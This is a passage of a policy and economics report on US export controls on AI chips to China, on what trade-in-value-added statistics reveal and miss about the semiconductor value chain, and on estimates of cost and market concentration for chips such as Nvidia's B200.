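# What value-chain data reveal about the effectiveness of AI chip export controls

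## What the export controls restrict and what would count as success

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to limit China's access to artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them. AI chips are the processors on which companies train and run AI models in data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes the rules and decides on licences. Japan and the Netherlands, home to important makers of chipmaking machines, agreed to align some of their own controls with those of the United States.

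People disagree about whether the export controls work. Officials and analysts judge them by different goals, and the relevant facts are spread across the value chain, the sequence of firms that each add something to a product. For an AI chip, that chain runs through several countries.

### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia's H200, which appears in the latest US rules, is a useful example of an AI chip. Nvidia is an American company that designs chips but owns no factories to make them. Its engineers lay out the H200's transistors, about 80 billion tiny switches, using electronic design automation (EDA) software from specialised firms such as Synopsys and Cadence. This produces a set of files that describe the chip layer by layer.

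Nvidia sends the files to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry, which is a company that manufactures other firms' designs. TSMC builds the circuits on wafers, round slices of silicon. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer through a photomask, which works like a stencil, and an etching machine cuts away whatever the pattern leaves exposed. TSMC repeats this cycle dozens of times and inspects the wafer between cycles.

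The two generations of lithography that matter here are deep ultraviolet (DUV) and the newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV), which prints finer lines in one pass. A factory without EUV can still print fine lines by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, a technique called multi-patterning, but this adds steps and causes more defects. The industry labels each manufacturing generation, or "node", in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means denser circuits. Chinese foundries have been trying to establish themselves at roughly 7 nm without EUV.

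A processor calculates faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that SK Hynix, Samsung and very few others make in their own factories. In advanced packaging, TSMC mounts six of these stacks beside the H200's processor on a shared silicon base. Contract manufacturers put the finished chips into servers, usually eight to a machine, and data-centre operators link thousands of them with fast connections to train one model. Export controls are conceivable only because one firm, or a handful, supplies nearly the whole world at several of these stages.

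### Two kinds of control and how far they reach

A control on chips denies the buyer computing power as soon as it takes effect. A control on manufacturing equipment doesn't affect the chips the buyer already has, but works over years by limiting what domestic factories can produce. HBM and design software fall in between, since a Chinese firm needs both to make its own AI chips. The two kinds of control are easy to confuse because BIS often issues them on the same day, but one can be tightened while the other is loosened, as happened in 2026.

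BIS uses numerical thresholds to decide which chips are advanced enough to control. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Multiplying by the length puts chips that work with long and short numbers on one scale. The H200 performs about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area, so that the controls can also cover small chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers.

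The controls also have to reach chips shipped from other countries, such as those TSMC makes in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule does this by applying US export controls to foreign-made items produced with American technology, software or equipment. Since advanced chip factories everywhere rely on American tools, the rule covers practically every advanced chip. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, traces the rule's expansion. In 2020 BIS widened it to cover any firm that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company. BIS added advanced computing and supercomputers in October 2022 and chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

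### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

Before 2022 Washington relied mainly on the Entity List, a register of named companies to which exporters may not sell controlled goods without a licence. The rule of 7 October 2022 covered all of China. It required licences for advanced chips, computers containing them, and equipment that a Chinese factory could use to make them. The rule covered a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for computing performance (4,800 on the TPP scale) and one for the speed of its links to other chips (600 gigabytes per second). Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia then cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

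BIS responded a year later with two rules. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed as a condition and required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and for weaker ones if their performance density was high enough. It also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery, which closed off purchases through foreign subsidiaries. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) refined the list of restricted machines. Nvidia again designed a chip to fit within the new limits. Its H20 had a TPP of just under 2,400 but carried fast memory, which the thresholds did not measure and which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users.

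The December 2024 package mainly targeted China's ability to make chips. It restricted HBM sales to all of China, controlled more equipment, including some DUV and multi-patterning tools, and added 140 companies to the Entity List. It also created two foreign direct product rules. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* explains that one covered advanced chipmaking equipment in general, while the other covered a broader list of tools bound for sixteen named organisations, including factories with ties to Huawei, subsidiaries of SMIC (China's largest foundry) and a firm developing HBM. Countries with matching controls of their own were exempt.

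In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. The United States and eighteen partners could have bought chips freely, while most other countries would have faced a ceiling on total computing power and a system of pre-approved data centres. For China, Russia and North Korea, BIS would have applied a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refuses an application unless there is a special reason to grant it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in the regulations for another year and a half. Exporters were unsure what still applied, and on 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that the 2023 licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to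 D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) ("D:5" is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China).

The US reversed course on the H20 within months. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the chip, which stopped sales, but by August it was granting licences on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted that the constitutional ban on export taxes and a statute that forbids BIS to charge for licences could be legal obstacles. Chinese regulators meanwhile raised security concerns about the H20. BIS also reversed course on chip design software, imposing a licence requirement in May and lifting it in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets.

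On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, turned the announcement into law. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names beside the H200, is only slightly below both limits, and Nvidia's newer chips exceed them.

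To qualify, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or divert foundry capacity from American customers. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped of that product for use in the United States, so an exporter that has shipped a million H200s for American use could ship at most 500,000 to China and Macau. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and block unauthorised remote use, and the application must list remote users in China and six other countries. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test samples from every shipment, and the testing must take place in the United States. Direct shipments from abroad, and sales to Chinese companies' operations in third countries, still face a presumption of denial.

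The testing condition also lets Washington collect its 25 percent. Chips from Taiwan must enter the United States before going on to China, and they are subject to a tariff on entry. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the tariff as applying to certain advanced chips not intended for American use. Taxing imports presumably also avoids the constitutional objection to taxing exports.

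Controls on chipmaking equipment, by contrast, tightened. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Moves to Block Chip Tool Shipments to China No.2 Foundry* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Commerce Department wrote to Lam Research, Applied Materials, KLA and other toolmakers to restrict supplies to two plants of Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, which officials suspected of making advanced chips. Such "is-informed" letters bind their recipients immediately, without the department having to write a rule. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would go further by covering immersion DUV machines, the most capable DUV type, and the servicing of machines already in China. It would give allies 150 days to align, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The Dutch government is resisting the bill on behalf of an industry led by ASML,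 the world's main supplier of lithography machines. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that ASML has up to $9 billion of sales at stake.

A September 2025 rule would have widened the Entity List to automatically include affiliates of listed companies, but BIS suspended the rule that November and has now extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

The most recent change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, keeps the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips worldwide, and requires licences for chips bound for foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with significant computing power. Two days earlier, Nvidia had told investors that it was no longer shipping H200s to China. Reuters' *Nvidia stops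 shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October and gave no reason for stopping. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing was restricting imports.

### Four tests of success

The stated aims of these rules are not all consistent. In 2023 BIS justified the equipment controls as necessary to restrict China's military modernisation. Morrison Foerster's lawyers describe the long-run aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for the most capable AI models. When BIS opened H200 sales, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is a reason to export more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concluded that Washington has not decided what outcome it wants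 or how to measure progress towards it. People debating whether the controls "work" apply four different tests, and any one body of evidence bears on one or two of them.

**Fewer exports.** Customs records and company accounts show fairly directly whether fewer controlled goods go to China, but they are weak evidence of why. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, so a low figure for mainland imports reflects a Chinese decision at least as much as an American one. American export rules also treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the same chips can count as exported in one set of figures and as undelivered in another.

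One measure of success is whether Chinese companies have less computing power than they would have had without the controls. Exports can fall while their computing power rises, because they also get it from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, from smugglers, and from data centres abroad that rent it out. Estimates of the total stock of chips help with this test, as do court records of smuggling, although a prosecution proves only that particular shipments took place. Nobody can observe what China would have had without the controls, and growth from one year to the next does not by itself mean they failed.

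One measure of success is slower Chinese chipmaking. The useful data for judging this are output, the share of chips on each wafer that work, and the node a foundry has reached. Value-added statistics and studies of market concentration show the stages at which China depends on foreign suppliers. They therefore indicate how much a cut-off could hurt, but they don't measure the harm it has done.

This test can conflict with the previous one. A ban on Nvidia's chips removes Huawei's strongest competitor from the Chinese market, and some of the parties whose views the Congressional Research Service collected argue that controls encourage China to build its own technology. Others reply that Beijing set out to do so in 2014, long before the bans. The Institute for Security and Technology likewise found that H200 sales did not appear to be altering that course. The effect of a ban depends largely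 on what holds Chinese chipmakers back. If they lack customers, the ban helps them by supplying some, but if they lack machines and memory, extra customers do them little good for now.

**Weaker or later Chinese AI models.** This outcome matters most to people worried about frontier AI, but it is the furthest removed from what customs officers can check. Researchers compare the scores and release dates of Chinese and American models. But a model's quality also depends on its makers' methods, data and staff, so the gap between the models doesn't isolate the effect of chips. Scores also don't measure how widely a company can deploy its model. A company may match a rival's best model but lack the chips to run it for more than a fraction of the people who want to use it.

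## What trade-in-value-added statistics measure and what they miss

When a server full of AI chips crosses a border, customs officers record its whole price as an export of the country it leaves. That country may only have assembled the server, and the record omits the countries whose firms designed the chips, manufactured them and made the memory. Trade in value added (TiVA) statistics correct for this by crediting each country with the value of what its firms produced minus the inputs they bought from other firms. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, publishes TiVA statistics that cover nearly the whole world economy.

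Trade-in-value-added statistics are useful for studying export controls because they trace dependence through intermediaries. A Chinese car maker that buys no chips from Taiwan may still depend on Taiwanese chips inside the control units it imports from Germany. The arithmetic for finding such links is fairly simple, and most of the method's limits follow from it.

### From purchases to value added

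OECD statisticians start from an inter-country input-output (ICIO) table, which records what every industry in every country bought from every other in a given year. Each row is a seller, such as Korean electronics, and each column is a buyer. Some buyers are industries that use up what they buy in making something else. The others are final users: households, governments, and firms buying equipment. *Development of OECD Inter-Country Input-Output Database and related indicators, 2025 edition* (Yamano, Webb and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which has more than 4,000 rows covering 80 economies and a block for the rest of the world, each with 50 industries.

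The statisticians first divide each purchase by the buyer's total output. This gives an input coefficient, the amount of one input that goes into a dollar of the buyer's product. The coefficients form a matrix, A. Since A contains only direct purchases, they then compute the Leontief inverse, B = (I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry in B is the total output a seller must produce, to supply the buyer directly and through other firms, for each dollar of the buyer's product sold to final users. Finally, they multiply that output by the seller's value-added share, the fraction of its revenue that it doesn't spend on inputs.

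In a hypothetical supply chain of three countries, the first produces chip materials and imports no inputs. The second makes chips and spends 20 cents on those materials for every dollar of chips. The third assembles computers, spends 25 cents on those chips for every dollar of computers, and exports one dollar's worth of computers to a customer elsewhere.

| Country's product | Bought directly per $1 of computers (A) | Output needed in all (B) | Value added per $1 of own output | Value added in the $1 export |
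|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials | 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Chips | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Computers | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Total | | 1.30 | | 1.00 |

The computer maker buys nothing directly from the materials country, so the entry for materials in A is zero. The entry in B is 0.05, because the 25 cents of chips in each dollar of computers require 5 cents of materials. Adding up I + A + A² + A³ and so on gives the same answer. A² contains the purchases two steps back, A³ those three steps back, and the later terms are all zero in this example. Real economies have loops, since materials firms use computers too. If each dollar of materials took ten cents of computers, the assembler would have to produce about $1.005 to deliver one dollar to the customer. The series would then never end, but its terms would shrink quickly, and inverting I − A adds them all up at once. The value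 added would still sum to exactly one dollar.

Customs records for the same chain add up to $1.30, because 5 cents of materials, 25 cents of chips and a dollar of computers each crossed a border. The extra 30 cents is double counting. The materials appear three times, in their own shipment, in the chips and in the computers, and the chip maker's 20 cents appears twice.

The basic method assumes that all firms in a country's industry use the same mix of inputs, so a dollar of electronics made for export contains the same inputs as a dollar made for the home market. This is wrong for China, where many factories assemble imported parts for export. Yamano and colleagues therefore keep separate accounts for Chinese processing exports and the rest of the Chinese economy, and make a similar split for Mexico.

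### Separating chips from computers

The standard trade-in-value-added (TiVA) tables don't show chip flows separately because they group chips with laptops, phones and measuring instruments in one industry, "computer, electronic and optical products". In *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (Ostertag 2026), a Washington think tank's ranking of countries by advanced industry built from TiVA data, this $1.6 trillion industry accounts for nearly two-thirds of advanced-industry output in both Taiwan and Vietnam. Taiwan's share comes mostly from chips, whereas Vietnam largely assembles devices, but the data don't distinguish between the two.

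In the OECD working paper *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues (2023) divided the electronics industry into semiconductors and everything else. Five economies (Korea, Japan, Malaysia, Taiwan and the United States) publish national tables detailed enough to show what chip makers buy and who buys chips. Haramboure and colleagues applied the proportions from those tables to the ICIO coefficients for every year from 1995 to 2018. They used borrowed coefficients for other countries, giving EU members the average of Japan and the United States, Singapore the average of Korea and Taiwan, and China those of Malaysia.

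They then had to fit the international flows to trade records. They first assumed that chips made up the same share of a country's imported electronics inputs as of its domestic ones. This didn't match recorded chip trade, so they scaled each row until sales from one country to another agreed with the trade data. Next, they scaled each column until chips and other electronics added up to the original total. This upset the rows again, so they repeated the two adjustments until both conditions held. They also set final demand for chips to zero, which is reasonable because people seldom buy a bare chip.

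For studying export controls, the procedure is weakest in its treatment of China. Malaysia's detailed table dates from 2010, and its industry is known mainly for assembling and testing chips made by others. If a Chinese foundry replaced imported chemicals with domestic ones, tables built this way would barely change.

The share of world production that rests on borrowed coefficients may also be larger than the paper suggests. Haramboure and colleagues report that the five economies with detailed tables accounted for 75 percent of world chip value added in 2018. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that the five largest producers, which include China but not Malaysia, accounted for about three quarters. In the National Science Board's *Production Patterns of Knowledge- and Technology-Intensive Industries* (2026), a statistical report by the governing board of the US National Science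 Foundation, the 2018 shares of the five economies with detailed tables add up to about 56 percent.

### Chip value added from 1995 to 2018

In 1995 the United States and Japan produced more than half of the world's chip value added, and China, Korea and Taiwan together produced about 20 percent. By 2018 these shares had almost exactly reversed. Haramboure and colleagues put the 2018 share of China, Korea and Taiwan at "more than 50%" in one passage and about 60 percent in their summary, and the National Science Board's figures for that year come to 59 percent.

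Part of the American decline came from companies that kept chip design and outsourced manufacturing to foundries in Asia. These tables count design towards value added, so the decline means that design gains offset only part of the lost manufacturing. The tables can't show how a chip's value divides among design, fabrication and packaging, because they put all three in one industry.

Semiconductors were the most geographically concentrated industry in the dataset and the furthest from the final consumer, about as far as mining. Chips made up around 8 percent of the value of finished electronics in 2018, while coal, oil and gas made up 2 percent. In six other industries, including cars and machinery, chips and primary energy were about equally important as inputs. About half of all chip value added ended up in finished electronics.

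Haramboure and colleagues compared countries' exposure using foreign input reliance, which is the foreign chip output needed, directly or through other products, to produce one unit of a domestic industry's output. They averaged it over the seven industries that use chips most, weighted toward the larger ones. In the three-country example, the computer maker's reliance on foreign chips is 0.25 because the measure counts the chips' full value, including the materials in them. The measure can also include chips that arrive inside other imported parts, which a customs record of chip imports would miss.

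Reliance was highest in Asia, where China, Malaysia and Taiwan specialise in electronics and buy components from one another. American and European exposure came much more through vehicles, machinery and other manufacturing. No economy had the whole chain at home, and Haramboure and colleagues doubted that even very large national subsidies would change that.

China thus appears as both one of the largest chip producers and one of the economies most exposed to foreign chips, which is possible because countries make different kinds of chips. Haramboure and colleagues sorted 2021 export data into three classes and found that Taiwan led in logic chips, which process data, and Korea led in memory. China led in a mixed class of simpler parts such as diodes, voltage regulators and sensors. AI chips depend on logic and memory, so China was strongest in the class that matters least for them.

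### What newer figures add

The 2025 edition of the ICIO tables added separate rows for iron and steel and for shipbuilding, but chips still have none. The edition ends in 2022, so it covers less than three months of the main controls. According to Yamano and colleagues, China's most recent national table is for 2020 and the latest American one is for 2021, so the statisticians estimated both countries' 2022 flows from newer totals and the structure of earlier tables.

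The OECD does not appear to have repeated the chip split since 2023. *Extending the ICIO framework* (Cai, Zürcher and colleagues) presents three additions that the OECD scheduled for June 2026, covering multinational companies, trade in services, and tables with price changes removed, but none of them separates chips. According to the paper, releases also usually lag by several years, which limits their use for near-term policy. In May 2026 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis widened its value-added statistics to cover goods sold to American consumers, businesses and governments as well as exports (BEA, *Global Value Chains*, 2026). These single-country accounts can show how far an American industry depends on imported inputs, but they do not list Chinese buyers separately.

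The National Science Board's report has the closest thing to a newer chip series. It uses S&P Global data to give each economy's annual share of world value added through 2024 in electronic components and boards, a category slightly wider than semiconductors.

| Share of world value added, percent | 2002 | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 9.4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 30.1 | 31.0 | 29.5 |
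| Taiwan | 9.6 | 15.5 | 15.1 | 21.6 | 20.5 | 22.5 |
| United States | 31.0 | 18.9 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| South Korea | 4.4 | 10.8 | 15.2 | 11.8 | 10.5 | 11.0 |
| Japan | 22.3 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |

China's share tripled between 2002 and 2015 and has stayed between 28 and 31 percent since, so its growth stopped seven years before the main controls. It fell by 1.5 points in 2024, but this is weak evidence that the controls had an effect. Korea, which faced no such controls, lost almost five points between 2018 and 2023, probably mostly because memory prices fell. Changes of this size are common in an industry with such volatile prices.

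The National Science Board's series also doesn't distinguish AI processors from voltage regulators of the same total value. If Chinese factories lost ground in advanced chips but sold more simple ones, China's share could stay the same. One very expensive product line can also raise a country's share without the country processing more wafers, and some of Taiwan's gain since 2018 may have happened this way. The series records only production, not who bought from whom, so it can't be used to calculate foreign input reliance.

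The OECD can extend its whole-economy data past 2022 in two ways, one of which is to project the tables forward with recent national accounts and trade totals. OECD's *Trends in Global Value Chains* (2026) does this to 2024 and removes the effect of price changes. In its estimates, world electronics production still used more than 35 cents of imported inputs per dollar of output in 2024, and trade in inputs of all kinds was about 17 percent of world GDP, close to its 2022 peak.

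The foreign share of the value in China's exports fell by 3.3 percentage points between 2011 and 2024 at current prices, but by only 1.8 points after correcting for price changes, so part of the apparent move towards self-sufficiency was probably due to cheaper commodities. The fall came before the pandemic, and the OECD links it mainly to Chinese firms replacing foreign suppliers with domestic ones. After 2019 the foreign share rose. Firms kept shifting their purchases away from foreign suppliers, but China also exported more of the products that need many foreign parts, and this had a larger effect. The OECD presents this as accounting and makes no claim about causes. Even so, it shows why a rise or fall in the foreign share does not by itself prove whether substitution has succeeded.

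The other way is nowcasting, or estimating recent figures before the official data exist. OECD's *Global value chain repositioning* fitted several statistical and machine-learning models to past year-to-year changes in TiVA indicators, using data on output, trade, prices and employment, and kept the model that had forecast best for each country and sector. It estimated that the domestic share of value in exports, averaged over 41 economies, rose from 77 percent in 2022 to 77.6 percent in 2024, with a modest increase in computers and electronics. In five large emerging economies, including China, the share rose from 81.3 to 82.2 percent, then fell to 81.6 percent.

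The OECD's nowcasts of trade in value added are poorly suited to detecting the effect of export controls. The models are based on how value chains responded to ordinary changes in trade and prices, and a ban on one class of chip has few precedents. When the OECD checked earlier nowcasts against the official 2022 results, the errors were larger in manufacturing than in the economy as a whole.

### Parts of the chain that fall outside the tables

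A newer table with chips in their own row would still have gaps, the most important of which concerns machines. National accountants class the purchase of a machine as investment because the buyer doesn't use it up within the year. ICIO tables therefore count the purchase as final demand, like a new office building, and leave it out of the input coefficients for the chips the machine helps make.

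In the three-country example, suppose that 8 of the chip maker's 20 cents pay for wear on lithography and etching machines from a fourth country. The table still credits all 20 cents to the chip country and none to the fourth country. If accountants treated the wear as a purchased input, the chip country would get 12 cents and the fourth country 8. The actual tables likewise count the cost of an ASML lithography machine as part of the value added of the foundry that bought it.

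The machine's sale does show up elsewhere, in the OECD's indicator of the foreign value added contained in each country's investment. But that indicator groups chip tools with pumps, lifts and farm machinery, and doesn't link them to a chip factory or its output. Haramboure and colleagues acknowledge this limit and use customs data instead, in which exports of chipmaking machines were more concentrated than exports of logic chips. They also count design software and licensed processor designs among the capital goods on which the industry depends, so the design software that Washington briefly restricted in May 2025 is similarly hard to trace.

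This distorts the picture of American leverage in particular. The equipment controls and the foreign direct product rule work through the machines and software in other countries' factories, but the tables attribute the value those tools help to create to Taiwan, Korea and China. Judged by value added alone, the United States has lost much of its hold over the chip industry since the 1990s, which might suggest that its controls have weakened too. Haramboure and colleagues also point out that a cut in the supply of machines takes longer to reach customers than a cut in components, so the effect on chip output might not be visible for some years even in perfect data.

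The accounts also don't show whether buyers can replace a supplier. In the example, the materials country supplies 5 cents of a one-dollar computer. If that supply is cut off, the loss is small as long as the chip maker can buy the same material elsewhere, but if no one else makes it, neither the chip nor the computer can be made, and the loss is closer to the full dollar. The table is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires an economic model with assumptions about how easily buyers can switch.

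Stockpiles cause a similar problem. Yamano and colleagues explain that the tables count changes in inventories as final demand, which in effect assumes that everything used in a year was made that year. According to Haramboure and colleagues, Chinese technology companies were already stockpiling chips before the pandemic because they expected American bans. A company with a year's supply of chips is far less exposed to a sudden cut-off than the coefficients suggest, because it can produce as usual for a time even as its imports collapse.

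TiVA also assigns value to the country where production takes place, regardless of who owns the factory. Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China, and the value those factories add counts as Chinese, although the Korean companies decide what to make there and depend on American permission for some of the tools. The OECD's new data on multinationals separate foreign-owned from domestic firms, but only at the level of the whole electronics industry.

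The OECD removes estimated re-exports, which are goods that pass through a country without further processing. This is correct if the aim is to credit the country that made the product, but it removes the step that matters for tracing chips that reach China through a trading company in a third country. The source data are also thin. Hong Kong's last national table is for 2017, and the United Arab Emirates, added in the 2025 edition, has none for any year. A Chinese company that rents chips abroad would appear, if at all, as a buyer of information services.

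Some of these gaps have led researchers to compile other kinds of data. OECD's *Mapping the semiconductor value chain*, a 2025 policy paper, lists the datasets available for each segment of the industry. The OECD has since built a Semiconductor Production Database that counts the wafers factories can process, by economy and by manufacturing node, which distinguishes a plant making 7 nm logic from one making diodes. For trade, *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, from EconPol, a European network of economic research institutes, distinguishes 75 types of chip. It also finds that nine countries, including the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, dominate trade in chipmaking materials and equipment. However, Haramboure and colleagues note that a single trade code can cover chips of very different quality, and the controls depend on those differences.

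## Where cost, profit and market concentration lie in making an AI chip

The value-added tables combine the whole semiconductor industry into one category, so researchers use company accounts, supplier prices and factory records to study who does the work at each stage of production, what they charge and who else could do it. For an AI chip, most of the money goes to the designer, while the stages with the fewest capable suppliers receive very little.

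### How the industry's value divides by stage

The usual starting point is *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), which the Boston Consulting Group prepared with the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body of American chip companies. The report estimates how much each stage of the supply chain contributed to the industry's value added in 2022, and the American share of each stage.

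| Stage | Share of industry value added, percent | American share of the stage, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Design of logic chips | 30 | 65 |
| Design of memory chips | 9 | 25 |
| Design of simpler chips (analog, power, sensors) | 17 | 41 |
| Design software and licensed circuit designs | 3 | 68 |
| Manufacturing equipment | 12 | 47 |
| Materials | 5 | 9 |
| Wafer fabrication | 19 | 10 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 6 | 3 |

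The three kinds of design add up to 56 percent. The 2021 edition, which the OECD cites, put design at about half and fabrication at about a quarter. Overall, design accounts for roughly half or a little more, fabrication for a fifth to a quarter, and packaging for 5 or 6 percent. Design needs little machinery, but the designer usually owns the product and sets its price. Profit counts as value added, so a company that sells its chips for far more than it pays the foundry has high value added even if it employs few people.

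The American column mixes two measures. Varadarajan and colleagues counted revenue by company headquarters for design, software, equipment and materials, but capacity by factory location for fabrication and packaging. The choice matters most clearly in design. Companies headquartered in the United States had 51 percent of world design revenue in 2022, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) estimated that only 27 percent of the world's design work took place in the country, along with 12 percent of fabrication and less than 2 percent of packaging. Trade-in-value-added statistics follow the location of the work, so they tend to attribute much of what American design companies do to other countries. For export controls, headquarters is usually the better guide, because Washington can give orders to an American company wherever its engineers work.

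SIA's members sell to China, and its 2024 report argues for keeping their access to foreign customers. The report's split of value by stage doesn't obviously depend on that argument. The split has a larger weakness here because it averages over everything from car sensors to phone processors, and the value of an AI chip is divided quite differently.

### What Nvidia pays for a B200

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the inputs to AI, gives the most detailed public estimate of the B200's cost in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. It compares the $6,400 with reported selling prices of $30,000 to $40,000. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed that of the H200, and is too powerful for the case-by-case licences that BIS introduced in January 2026.

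The estimate begins with the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. A B200 has two, each about 800 square millimetres, which is close to the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC charges $17,000 for a wafer and that about 60 percent of dies this large work. A wafer has room for roughly 60 dies, so it yields about 36 good ones, and a pair costs roughly $900. The chip's 192 gigabytes of HBM, at about $15 a gigabyte, cost $2,900.

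TSMC does not publish a price for CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), its process for packaging these parts together, so Epoch AI derived one from TSMC's total revenue from advanced packaging. It estimated the share of that revenue that came from CoWoS and the share of CoWoS revenue that came from Nvidia, then divided Nvidia's portion by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips to get about $1,100 a chip.

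Some packages fail their final test, and the dies and memory inside can't be recovered. If 80 percent pass, Nvidia has to buy $4,750 worth of dies and memory to make one good chip containing $3,800 worth, so waste adds about $950 to the cost of each good chip. This is the least certain part of the estimate, with a range of $420 to $1,700, because the failure rate is a trade secret and probably fell as production matured. Boards, power components and assembly account for the remaining $500 or so.

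Logic dies make up less than 15 percent of the cost of making an AI chip, although the main export threshold is based on their computing performance. Memory costs about three times as much as the logic dies.

At a price of $35,000, the middle of the reported range, Nvidia keeps about $28,600, or 82 percent. Much of this is not profit, because it also pays for chip design and software development, which Epoch AI leaves out of the cost. Nvidia also earns most of its Blackwell revenue from servers and racks, where other components probably carry lower margins. Its company-wide gross margin has been about 73 percent. The other $6,400 includes some profit for suppliers, because TSMC and the memory makers build their own margins into their prices. The breakdown therefore shows whom Nvidia pays, but finding where the value added ends up would require a similar breakdown for each supplier.

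According to Epoch AI, memory's share of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. Packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent, and logic dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent. The four companies' spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Even when Epoch AI set the cost of memory at the bottom of its range and every other cost at the top, memory's share was 54 percent in late 2025. Memory's share of the B200's cost is lower, at 45 percent, but it would be about 57 percent if the ruined memory stacks were counted as memory costs.

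TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecasts that HBM prices will dip in 2026 and rise sharply in 2027. TrendForce also reports that the investment firm Bernstein expects HBM4, the newest type, to cost $53 a gigabyte by 2027. At that price, 192 gigabytes would cost about $10,000, which is more than Epoch AI estimates the whole B200 costs to make.

Published figures for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, are harder to use. Tom's Hardware reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of $55,000 per processor and about $7.8 million for a full rack, with memory at around 25 percent of the total. PC Gamer points out that these are the prices cloud companies pay. They include Nvidia's markup, so the 25 percent can't be used to tell whether memory has become a smaller share of Nvidia's own costs.

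### Who can supply each stage

Nvidia sells over 80 percent of the graphics processors that companies use for AI, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. Part of its advantage is CUDA, the software layer through which most AI programs run on its chips. Developers who switch suppliers may have to rewrite and retune a lot of code. Still, several other firms can design a capable AI chip. AMD sells one, and Google and Amazon design their own, which they mostly rent out through their cloud services. The OECD also lists Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei, so a lack of designers is not holding China back.

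All these designers need software from a much smaller group of suppliers. The OECD's 2025 paper on the semiconductor value chain examined each stage for bottlenecks and found critical inputs highly concentrated in particular regions. According to the paper, Cadence, Synopsys and Arm together hold more than 60 percent of the market for design software and 70 percent of that for licensed circuit designs. Cadence and Synopsys are American companies that sell the software, while Arm is British and mainly licenses processor designs.

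The mapping paper also sorts firms by how many stages they carry out, which matters for interpreting market shares. Foundry statistics mostly record manufacturing for outside customers, so they largely exclude Intel's manufacturing of its own processors.

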